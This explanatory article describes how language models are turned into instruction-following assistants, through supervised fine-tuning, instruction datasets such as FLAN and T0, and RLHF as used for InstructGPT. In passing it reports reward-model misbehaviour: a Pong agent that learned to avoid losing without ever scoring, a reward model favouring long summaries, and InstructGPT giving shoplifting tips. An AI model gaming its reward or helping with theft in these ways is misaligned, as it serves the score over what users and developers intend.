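# How language models were fine-tuned to follow instructions, and why the result is fragile

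## What a base language model does with an instruction

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Developers train these models in two main phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict a vast body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and command of language. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Post-training then uses a small fraction of the data to turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests. Researchers worked out the essentials of post-training in 2021 and 2022, first with written examples of good answers and then with human judgements of which answer was better. They were trying to solve the problem that a base model continues a request as it would any other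 text, so it may not carry the request out.

### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write text as tokens, which can be short words, fragments of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models from Abu Dhabi, have 250,624. Given the tokens so far, a model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to one.

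In pretraining the text itself supplies the right answer, because the next token is already there on the page. For a text of T tokens, the quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right token adds 0.69 to the sum, a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and a probability of 1 adds nothing. After each batch of text, an optimizer adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia. On a standard test text, GPT-3 reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 20.5, which is equivalent to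 the uncertainty of choosing among about twenty equally likely words.

To generate text, software draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Neither this procedure nor the training loss treats a request differently from other text, so the best prediction after a request is whatever tends to follow such a request in documents.

A base language model often does not respond to an instruction with an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows outputs of plain GPT-3 beside those of InstructGPT, a version fine-tuned on human demonstrations and preferences. Given the question of how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a closing quotation mark and four more questions, including how to get away with murder and how to win back an ex-girlfriend.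 It neither explained nor refused. A plausible reason is that a bare question on a web page often belongs to a list, such as a forum index or an article about what people ask. In such a list, another question is a likely next line, so giving it a high probability lowers the model's loss, even when the user wants an answer.

GPT-3 also continued other requests instead of carrying them out. Given a definition of "serendipity" and a request to use the word in a sentence, it wrote three more definitions, each followed by the same request. Asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote more story assignments. *Instructions and Alignment*, a set of lecture slides by O'Connor (2025), reproduces a textbook example in which the model was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and instead finished the English sentence by saying that the dog crossed the road.

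Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to bring out the contrast. In one example, GPT-3 responded to a question about a piece of code with four multiple-choice options, but they report that it answers that question about half the time. When the prompt was a news article followed by three numbered questions, GPT-3 wrote three numbered answers, one of them wrong. Reading exercises of that form usually continue with answers. So a base model sometimes follows instructions, when the answer is a likely continuation.

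### Prompts that make an answer likely

Until 2022 the usual remedy was to rewrite the prompt. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with three kinds of prompt, without changing the model's weights. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one worked example, and a few-shot prompt included as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many. The gain was much smaller on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, where the score rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with many. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike what GPT-3 had seen in pretraining.

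In LAMBADA, one of the tests Brown and colleagues used, a model must predict the hidden last word of a passage. A language model can't tell from the passage alone that exactly one word should come next, so it also gives probability to longer continuations. Several fill-in-the-blank examples make this clear, and they raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%. A single example lowered it to 72.5%. Brown and colleagues left open whether examples in a prompt teach a model something new or help it recognize a task from pretraining. For LAMBADA, recognition seems the better description.

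Worked examples suit one task at a time, but an assistant has to handle any request. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general prompt. Two researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote it as fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a human and an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. They placed these before the user's message, which began a fifteenth conversation for the base model to continue. The end of the reply also came from prediction. When the model produced the label "Human:", it had started the other speaker's turn, so the software stopped it.

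The prompt was written quickly, before there were any tests to tune it on, and it worked surprisingly well. On about two hundred hand-written comparisons between a better and a worse reply, the prompted models chose the better one more often, and the benefit grew with model size. Their output also became less toxic. None of the fourteen conversations in the prompt contains a refusal, yet the models often steered away from harmful behaviour. With the prompt, the smaller models did worse on programming tests, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. A shorter prompt with a single conversation did worse with human raters. The raters did not evaluate models without any prompt, because these would rarely have kept to the dialogue format.

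The fourteen conversations took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens that the models could process at once. Training on the conversations instead would free that space, but Askell and colleagues explain that training and prompting have different effects. Given a prompt C, the model outputs the probability of a text X given C, written P(X|C). Training on C changes P(X) by making texts like C more probable in general. For example, a model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. After fine-tuning on that list, a model does not open with 64, though it will continue a count that someone has started.

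Their solution, context distillation, trains a new model without the prompt to match the probabilities of the old model with it:

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the new one, and D_KL is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. The distilled model came close to the prompted one, with raters preferring the prompted model about 53% of the time.

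The authors did not expect prompting to be enough. They feared that it would only teach a model to imitate a mixture of what its training text already contained, so that the model might sound honest without being honest. For instance, it might imply that it could book a flight when it could not. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) stresses that a base model given such a prompt is still predicting text. The prompt makes helpful replies the most probable text, and the paper describes the assistant as a character in that text.

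### Two different objectives

Ouyang and colleagues attributed the problem to the training objective. They wrote that predicting the next token of a web page is different from the objective to "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely", and that language modelling is in this sense misaligned with what users want. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the public announcement of InstructGPT, gives the same explanation.

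If they are right, better prediction alone will not solve the problem, and Ouyang and colleagues say that a larger model is not inherently better at following a user's intent. The evidence on size is somewhat mixed. Askell and colleagues found that, without any prompt, their larger models chose the better reply somewhat more often than the smaller ones but also wrote more toxic text. With prompting, a base model can often produce the answer, so the mismatch in objectives explains its default behaviour better than it explains any lack of ability.

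### What counts as following an instruction

Instruction-following means producing the response that a request calls for, without worked examples or other coaxing. Ouyang and colleagues had to define this precisely enough for the people they hired to rate outputs. Raters marked whether an output failed at the task itself and, separately, whether it met explicit constraints in the instruction, such as a limit of two paragraphs. They also had to infer intent that the user never stated, which covers such things as truthfulness and the avoidance of harm.

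A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. One prompt from the training data was a request for two bullet points about a passage on the job market, a positive trend and a negative one, each with a hyphen, a capital letter and a full stop. GPT-3 continued the article. InstructGPT did the task and followed the format, but its first bullet point described job gains as growing when, according to the passage, they were slowing. Another prompt was a request for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 wrote the recipe's next step. InstructGPT wrote a list, but it invented quantities and included a cup of chopped zucchini pulp as an item to buy. When a user asked in Swedish for a short story about a frog, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English. The instruction didn't rule that out, but a Swedish reader would probably not have wanted it.

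Unstated intent is the hardest of these to train because someone has to guess it. The raters were not the users, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's guess may have differed from what the user intended. The researchers also told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when judging training data, and InstructGPT answered the question about the grocery store with tips for stealing.

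### The order of the training stages

Developers now usually add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. Midtraining keeps the next-token objective but uses selected documents, with a lot of mathematics, code and long texts. Post-training then combines several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. In preference training, it learns from judgements of which of two or more answers is better. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of this data is formatted with a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's.

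The order of steps within post-training varies. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* started the post-training of its largest model with reinforcement learning, training a separate copy for each of five kinds of work. It then merged the copies into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning.

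Post-training is still a small part of training, though it has grown. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. *OLMoTrace* (2025) reports that OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 4,575 billion tokens in pretraining, 34 billion in midtraining and 1.6 billion in post-training, so post-training accounted for about one token in three thousand. The largest K2-Horizon model saw 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and 1.9 trillion in midtraining, and its supervised fine-tuning alone used 330 billion. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, training the base model took about 47 days. Post-training took about 9 days, during which Ettinger and colleagues ran each of its stages several times to find good settings.

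A base model of 2026 has also been trained on more instruction data than GPT-3 was. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put such data into midtraining, and so did the K2-Horizon team, which included transcripts of agents at work, formatted in the chat template.

Even so, many recent base models fail tests that require them to behave like an assistant. In *ContractBench* (2026), a set of 33 tasks that require calling software tools, all ten base models scored zero. The paper attributes this to their lack of post-training. But a model can score zero because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the expected format, and *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) suggests that format explains part of the failure. Six of its eight base models scored zero on a tool-calling test until the researchers added a simple harness, software that adapts the prompt and reads the output. The other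 two, both from the Qwen3.5 family, already produced usable tool calls when given the chat template of their post-trained versions.

### What "fragile" means

A trained behaviour is fragile if a change that should not affect it makes it disappear. This excludes cases where a new wording asks for something else and so calls for a different response, where someone removes a model's refusals by retraining it for that purpose, and where the model could never do the task.

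Three kinds of change test instruction-following. The mildest is a change of wording or context, such as a paraphrase, a different layout or an irrelevant paragraph before the request. Signs of this problem predate InstructGPT. Askell and colleagues found that formatting details changed accuracy on LAMBADA far more than their fourteen conversations did, and they remarked that this might itself count as an alignment problem.

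Further training is a harsher test of a model's behaviour as an assistant. Companies and private users routinely fine-tune finished models on their own data, which changes the same weights that hold the old behaviour. If the data is harmless and unrelated to how the model treats instructions, that behaviour ought to survive.

The last test is a situation unlike the training examples. It requires the most judgement, because someone has to decide what the examples should have taught. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the false premise and suggested several reasons. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because few of their training prompts contained false premises.

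## Fine-tuning on written examples of instructions and answers

To get an answer from a base model, users have to word each prompt so that an answer is the likely continuation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's weights so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of the request alone. Developers keep the next-token objective of pretraining but train the model on requests with good answers. When the examples pair instructions with answers, researchers call the method instruction tuning. In 2021 three groups found that instruction tuning also improved models on kinds of task that were missing from their training data.

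### The procedure

Developers first collect the pairs and then wrap each one in a chat template. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a textbook chapter, treats the choice of template as the start of post-training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes the template of OLMo 2, in which a conversation opens with an end-of-text marker, a marker for the user's turn and a line break. Another marker opens the assistant's turn. The turn markers serve the same purpose as the label "Human:" in Anthropic's fourteen conversations. Developers usually store the template with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so that the model receives the same markers in training and in use.

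The loss comes next. Let x be everything in the template before the answer, and let y₁ to y_N be the tokens of the answer:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the pretraining loss, except that developers mask the instruction's tokens, meaning they leave them out of the sum. The model still reads those tokens but isn't trained to predict them.

Suppose the instruction is to translate "the small dog" into French, the answer is "le petit chien", and each French word is one token. The model gives "le" a probability of 0.5, then "petit" 0.25, then "chien" 0.8. The loss is the mean of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, which are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so it is about 0.77. More than half of it comes from "petit", which had the lowest probability. If training raised the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the loss would fall to 0.44. During training, the model predicts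 each word from the correct earlier words, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes.

Finally, the optimizer updates the weights after each batch, as in pretraining. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) turned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters into FLAN, one of the first instruction-tuned models. They made 30,000 updates, less than 2% of the number made in pretraining. Each batch held 8,192 tokens, for a total of about 246 million. The fine-tuning took 60 hours on 128 processor cores.

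### Which tokens should count

Real data is more complicated than one question and one answer. For a conversation with several turns, the book's publisher, Manning, lists two options in its summary of the chapter: train only on the assistant's last turn, or train on every assistant turn and mask the user's. When the assistant uses software tools, the transcript also contains the tools' responses, which neither the user nor the assistant wrote. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a recipe for midtraining, counts the assistant's tool calls towards the loss but not the tools' responses, because training on the responses as well gave worse results after SFT. This is plausibly because a model doesn't need to predict what a tool will return. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and it is less settled whether that reasoning should count towards the loss.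 *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) sets up a comparison between including the reasoning in the loss and leaving it out.

Some researchers have questioned the convention of masking the instruction. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats masking as one case of a loss with separate weights for the instruction's tokens and the answer's tokens. Masking sets the instruction's weight to zero. Weighting both equally amounts to more pretraining, on documents that are dialogues.

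Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, counted the instruction in full when computing the training loss, along with the answer. This helped most when long instructions came with short answers, and when there were few examples. In the most favourable case, the score on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of answers to open-ended requests, more than doubled. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to less overfitting. If a page-long instruction has a ten-word answer, a model trained only on the answer has very little text to learn from and may memorize it. They don't propose their method as a general replacement, and with large datasets and long answers the choice probably matters much less.

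### Academic datasets rewritten as instructions

Early researchers could build most of their examples from existing datasets. The field had produced hundreds of these for separate tasks, such as translation or judging whether a film review was positive. Each dataset already had inputs and correct outputs, so researchers only had to add an instruction. They could then train a model on some kinds of task and test it on others.

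In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) took their instructions from the guidelines that dataset builders had given to paid workers. They split the guidelines into single steps, such as writing a question about a paragraph or writing a wrong answer to it. Their dataset, Natural Instructions, had 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. Each task came with a definition, things to avoid, and good and bad examples. The researchers trained BART, a small model with 140 million parameters, on 49 tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. BART scored 13 without instructions and 32 with them.

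The first of those numbers comes from a model that had to guess what to do with its input, so a large gap is unsurprising. A more informative result is that, as Mishra and colleagues added training tasks, only the model given instructions kept improving on unseen ones. So the instructions helped the model apply what it learned on some tasks to others. It still scored far below copies of BART trained separately on each test task, which averaged 66.

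Mishra and colleagues also point out that BART beat GPT-3, a model over a thousand times larger, by 32 to 24. But that ranking depends on the prompt. When they removed the bad examples from the instructions, GPT-3 rose to 44 and BART only to 35.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on a large model, which they called FLAN. They grouped 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging whether one was positive. To test a cluster, they fine-tuned a model on the other clusters, leaving out any that were too similar to the one being tested. The model tested on translation, for example, was fine-tuned without any translation data. With the best template for each dataset, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had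 examples in its prompt.

Comparing FLAN with its own base model gives a better idea of what the training did. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, another measure of overlap with a reference.

| Test | Base model, no examples | Base model, examples in the prompt | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
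| SST-2 (tone of film reviews) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| ANLI, first round (does one text follow from another?) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

On the first three tests, the fine-tuned model scored about as well as the base model had with a few examples in the prompt. The base model already had the knowledge, and fine-tuning let it use that knowledge when given only an instruction. On ANLI, examples in the prompt did not help the base model, but FLAN gained eight points without having seen that kind of task in fine-tuning. It was still far from reliable, since guessing scores 33.3.

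Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN's performance depended on the instructions themselves. They trained one copy of the model on bare inputs and outputs, and another on inputs labelled with the name of the dataset. When given ordinary instructions on four held-out task clusters, the first copy averaged 37.3 and the second 46.6, against 55.2 for FLAN, so training on many tasks was not enough without the instructions.

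The method helped little on tasks that already amounted to continuing text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, many of which were written as unfinished sentences.

A month after FLAN, Sanh, Webson and colleagues published a similar experiment in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). Their model, T0, has 11 billion parameters and started from T5, an older Google model. They too used 62 datasets in twelve types of task, but they kept four types out of training so that they could test a single model on all four. Thirty-six volunteers wrote the prompts. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets, though it is about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size.

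One of the two exceptions was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the best ending for a passage. T0 scored a median of 33.7% with instructions and 57.9% after the researchers removed them, so the instructions kept the model from doing as well as it could.

The two experiments gave different results for small models. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters and below worse at unseen tasks, and they suggested that learning about forty tasks had used up the models' capacity. Sanh and colleagues saw gains at 3 billion parameters. They suggested that this was because T5's pretraining had included filling in missing words, which may suit this kind of learning better, and because their prompts were more varied. Neither group tested these explanations. A fixed minimum size seems unlikely, though, because BART had also improved at 140 million parameters.

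### Number of tasks against variety

In 2022 Google combined FLAN's data with T0's and several other collections to make Flan 2022, which had 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. Google used it to train Flan-PaLM, a version of its PaLM model with 540 billion parameters, and a series of smaller models named Flan-T5. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) studied which parts of the recipe mattered, mostly on a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. One of the held-out tests was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. With no examples in the prompt, the T5 model scored 50.3% when tuned on Flan 2022, 46.1% when tuned on an extended version of T0's data, and 41.4% when tuned on FLAN's. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles chosen for their difficulty, the model tuned on the original FLAN data did slightly better than the one tuned on Flan 2022, scoring 28.1% against 26.2%.

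Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of the number of training tasks by training models on random subsets, ranging from eight tasks to the whole collection. Scores on tasks in the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined. Scores on MMLU rose by a roughly equal amount each time the number of tasks doubled, except in the smallest model, whose score peaked before the full collection was used. A developer should therefore stop adding tasks early if the model only needs to do a few things well, and keep adding them if it needs to handle unforeseen requests.

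These counts don't reflect that some tasks help more than others. Longpre and colleagues warn that a model can get too many tasks from a single source, and that adding tasks beyond 1,800 may help little without attention to diversity and quality. Some of their largest effects came from variety that took almost no effort to add. Without the turned-around tasks, the MMLU score fell from 50.3% to 41.7%. Putting worked examples into a tenth of the training prompts improved results on prompts that had none. Wei and colleagues had likewise found that more clusters generally helped, but that adding the sentiment datasets did very little.

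*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a field divided between collections of over a million examples and small, carefully chosen ones, of which LIMA, with a thousand examples, is the best known. The two sides had partly different goals. The large collections were built to improve accuracy across academic tests, and many of their answers were a word or a phrase, whereas people who talk to an assistant ask for advice, explanations and drafts.

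### Letting a model write the answers

Good answers to open-ended requests are expensive. OpenAI hired people to write them for InstructGPT. *Self-Instruct* (Wang et al., 2022) used a cheaper source, the language model itself. People wrote 175 seed instructions, and GPT-3 used samples of these to produce new instructions with inputs and answers. This works because a base model tends to continue a list of tasks with more tasks, a tendency that also makes it a poor assistant. A filter removed poor and repetitive instructions, the rest were added to the pool, and the process was repeated. GPT-3 was then fine-tuned on the resulting set of about 82,000 examples.

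Alpaca, a 2023 model from Stanford University, kept Self-Instruct's method for producing instructions but took the answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a stronger model that already followed instructions, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). The dataset had 52,000 pairs. Alpaca was thus trained to imitate a company's product, rather than on its own filtered output as in Self-Instruct. Many open models followed, and some appeared to come close to ChatGPT.

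*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) examined such imitations and found that they resembled the stronger models mainly in style. Training on a stronger model's answers improved a weaker model's manner, persona and adherence to instructions, but not its factual accuracy, programming or problem solving. Paid raters had trouble noticing these shortcomings, probably because a confident, well-organized answer looks right to someone who doesn't check it. The paper concluded that the way to improve open models was to build better base models.

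Imitation improved adherence to instructions, among other things, although their result is often quoted as a verdict against it. They also infer that a group with a base model as good as a rival's could copy the rival's persona and behaviour without paying for human annotation. Imitation therefore worked as a cheap way to get a model to follow instructions, but it fails when a developer also hopes to get the stronger model's knowledge.

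### What full fine-tuning can damage

Instruction tuning may also make a model lose some of what it knew. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of updating a model's weights. Full fine-tuning changes all or most of them. LoRA, which takes less computing power, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of numbers that adjust their effect. The researchers tuned Llama 2 and other open models with both methods on several datasets, from LIMA's thousand examples to a mixture of 326,000. GPT-4 and human experts then judged the answers.

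Models trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples gave more factual and more useful answers than fully fine-tuned models trained on 326 times as many. In medicine, a LoRA model trained on general instructions also beat a fully fine-tuned model trained on 52,000 medical instruction-answer pairs. The LoRA models' scores stayed about the same when the dataset grew by a factor of 52 or 326.

To find out why, Ghosh and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of each tuned model with those of its base model. With LoRA, the two differed mainly in the first few words of a sentence, and after that the tuned model mostly wrote what the base model would have written. Full fine-tuning shifted the probabilities throughout. When a fully fine-tuned model got a fact wrong, the wrong words had often come from a training example on a similar subject. The model had learned to write long, detailed answers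 like those in its training data, and when it didn't know enough to do so, it used material from those examples. Models trained on simplified versions of the answers invented less.

Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a loss of knowledge, but their main comparison shows only that full fine-tuning produced less accurate models than LoRA did. It did not test the same facts before and after training. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) did this on a small scale, fine-tuning a model on the identifiers of terms from a biological database and tracking 43 identifiers that the model already knew. The model forgot some of them during training, and it forgot those missing from the training data much more often than those included.

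The damage is probably not inevitable. Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods and trained on the data three times, and gentler training might have done less harm. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 also outperformed all of their models, which they attribute to preference training or to better and more plentiful data. Their experiments do show that a developer using ordinary public datasets can make a model sound more helpful while making it less accurate.

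### Instruction data in 2026

Most instruction data now comes from models. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) describes a move from benchmarks rewritten by hand to synthetic examples, driven by the cost of human writing. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, uses datasets with answers from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and OpenAI's open models, among others. Developers also replace the answers when better models appear. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced completions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

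The datasets for assistants have grown, but they are still smaller than academic collections of 2022 such as Flan 2022, which had 15 million examples. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports 939,104 prompts for OLMo 2. Olmo 3 had 2.1 million examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused them, counts 302,406 from a collection of real chatbot conversations and 227,579 on tool use. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 3.7 million text samples for an open multimodal model.

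Training examples have become far longer. FLAN's training cut inputs off at 1,024 tokens and answers at 256. *Motif 3* (2026) trains on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, long enough to hold a complete attempt at a problem, including every tool call. Such transcripts make up a large share of some datasets. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), about 75% of the SFT tokens come from examples of an agent writing software. Another 22% come from examples unrelated to agents, which the developers included so that the model would not forget its other abilities. In *Rufus-Air*, mathematics and coding agents make up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the tokens.

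Developers also check more of what they train on. *Apertus 1.5* kept only tool-use data that had been verified by running it, and did not accept another model's approval instead. Its developers gave a trial version of the model eight attempts at each of a set of problems with checkable answers. Problems it solved at least once went into the final dataset without written-out reasoning, and the developers added a verified chain of reasoning to the rest. *Motif 3* used a trial model to find the decisions that tend to ruin an attempt, then added corrected versions of them to the training data.

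In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation passes on style more readily than ability. Developers now rely on imitation more than ever, but with different material. A checked solution with its intermediate steps contains much more information about how to solve a problem than a polished chat reply does, so the 2023 finding may not apply to it. Models trained by imitation still have difficulty with unfamiliar situations. An agent's scaffold, the software around it, determines which tools it has and how it must call them. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, what a model learns from one scaffold's transcripts transfers poorly to other scaffolds, so the model's developers collected transcripts from more than ten.

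## Training on human preferences

Supervised fine-tuning needs good answers to imitate, which a person or another model must first write. Its loss also doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from harmless choices between synonyms, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Preference training relies instead on people's judgements of which answer is better, and people can often recognize a good answer that they could not have written.

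OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT and then to build ChatGPT. The drawback is that the model learns to produce whatever gets approval, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

### From simulated robots to summaries

The method comes from reinforcement learning. Somebody normally has to write a formula for the score, called the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward from people. They showed them pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to score the clips so that the scores predicted people's choices:

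P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the total scores of the two clips. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. The robot trained on the reward model's scores while people kept comparing new clips of its behaviour.

With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 900, which took less than an hour, the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward formula existed. They also found that people had to keep giving feedback during training. When all the comparisons came from the beginning, the reward model could miss part of the goal. A program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, and the same rally repeated endlessly.

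Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 human comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate written summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on human comparisons also wrote good summaries of news articles, although they had been fine-tuned only on Reddit posts.

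Part of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, which cover more of a post. In the larger models, length explained about a third of the difference between the two kinds of training. The reward model was also biased towards length. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, whereas human judges chose it 76.4% of the time.

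The researchers also had to supervise their raters closely, because raters in an earlier OpenAI project had approved summaries that the researchers considered poor. This time the team trained the raters, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, while the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%. Since even careful judges often disagree about which answer is better, a reward model can't predict every choice correctly.

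### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI extended the method, in three stages, from summaries to any request an assistant might receive. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the human work through the freelance platform Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. They had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognized harmful outputs.

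Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. For the first version, the contractors had to write the prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for writing, such as a story. Classification and question answering, which academic datasets such as FLAN's focus on, made up only about 18%.

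In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the contractors' written answers to about 13,000 prompts, going through the data 16 times. The loss on held-out examples started getting worse after the first pass, which would normally be a reason to stop, but raters preferred the models that had trained for longer.

The second stage produced the reward model. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking gives one comparison for each pair of answers, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the largest version of InstructGPT, because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

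For one comparison, the reward model's loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other answer, and r is the score. Training averages this loss over all the pairs in a ranking. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability, the same one that Christiano's formula gives.

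Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the reward model gives the contractor's choice a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the contractor had preferred the other answer, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training would then have lowered the first score and raised the second. The loss depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss. The researchers set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

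The reward model correctly predicted the choices of the contractors whose data it was trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. Two contractors agreed with each other about as often.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on another 31,000 customer prompts, without any new human labels, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. PPO makes the answer's tokens more likely if it scores above that estimate and less likely if it scores below, keeping each update small. The process then repeats with new answers.

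A high score was only part of what the training maximized. The full objective was

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

where π is the model in training, π_SFT is the model from the first stage, z is a piece of pretraining text, and E stands for an average. The term with β is the KL penalty. It lowers the reward for answers that have become much more likely than they were after the first stage, and its average is β times the KL divergence between the two models. Suppose the reward model gives an answer 1.2, and the model is now 22,000 times as likely to write that answer as it was at the start. The logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so with β set to 0.02 the penalty is 0.2 and the final reward is 1.0. Stiennon and colleagues, who had used the same penalty, gave two reasons for it. It keeps the model from settling on one type of answer, and it keeps the answers similar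 to those that the reward model saw in its own training, since scores for unfamiliar text may be meaningless.

The last term, with γ, is the ordinary pretraining objective. The researchers added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at reading comprehension, at choosing the ending of a passage and at translating French into English. They called this decline an alignment tax. Mixing in pretraining text reversed most of it, although the model remained behind GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. A stronger KL penalty worked less well because it lowered the reward without restoring all of the lost ability.

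The reinforcement learning took about twelve times as much computation as the first stage, at 60 petaflop/s-days against 4.9. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640.

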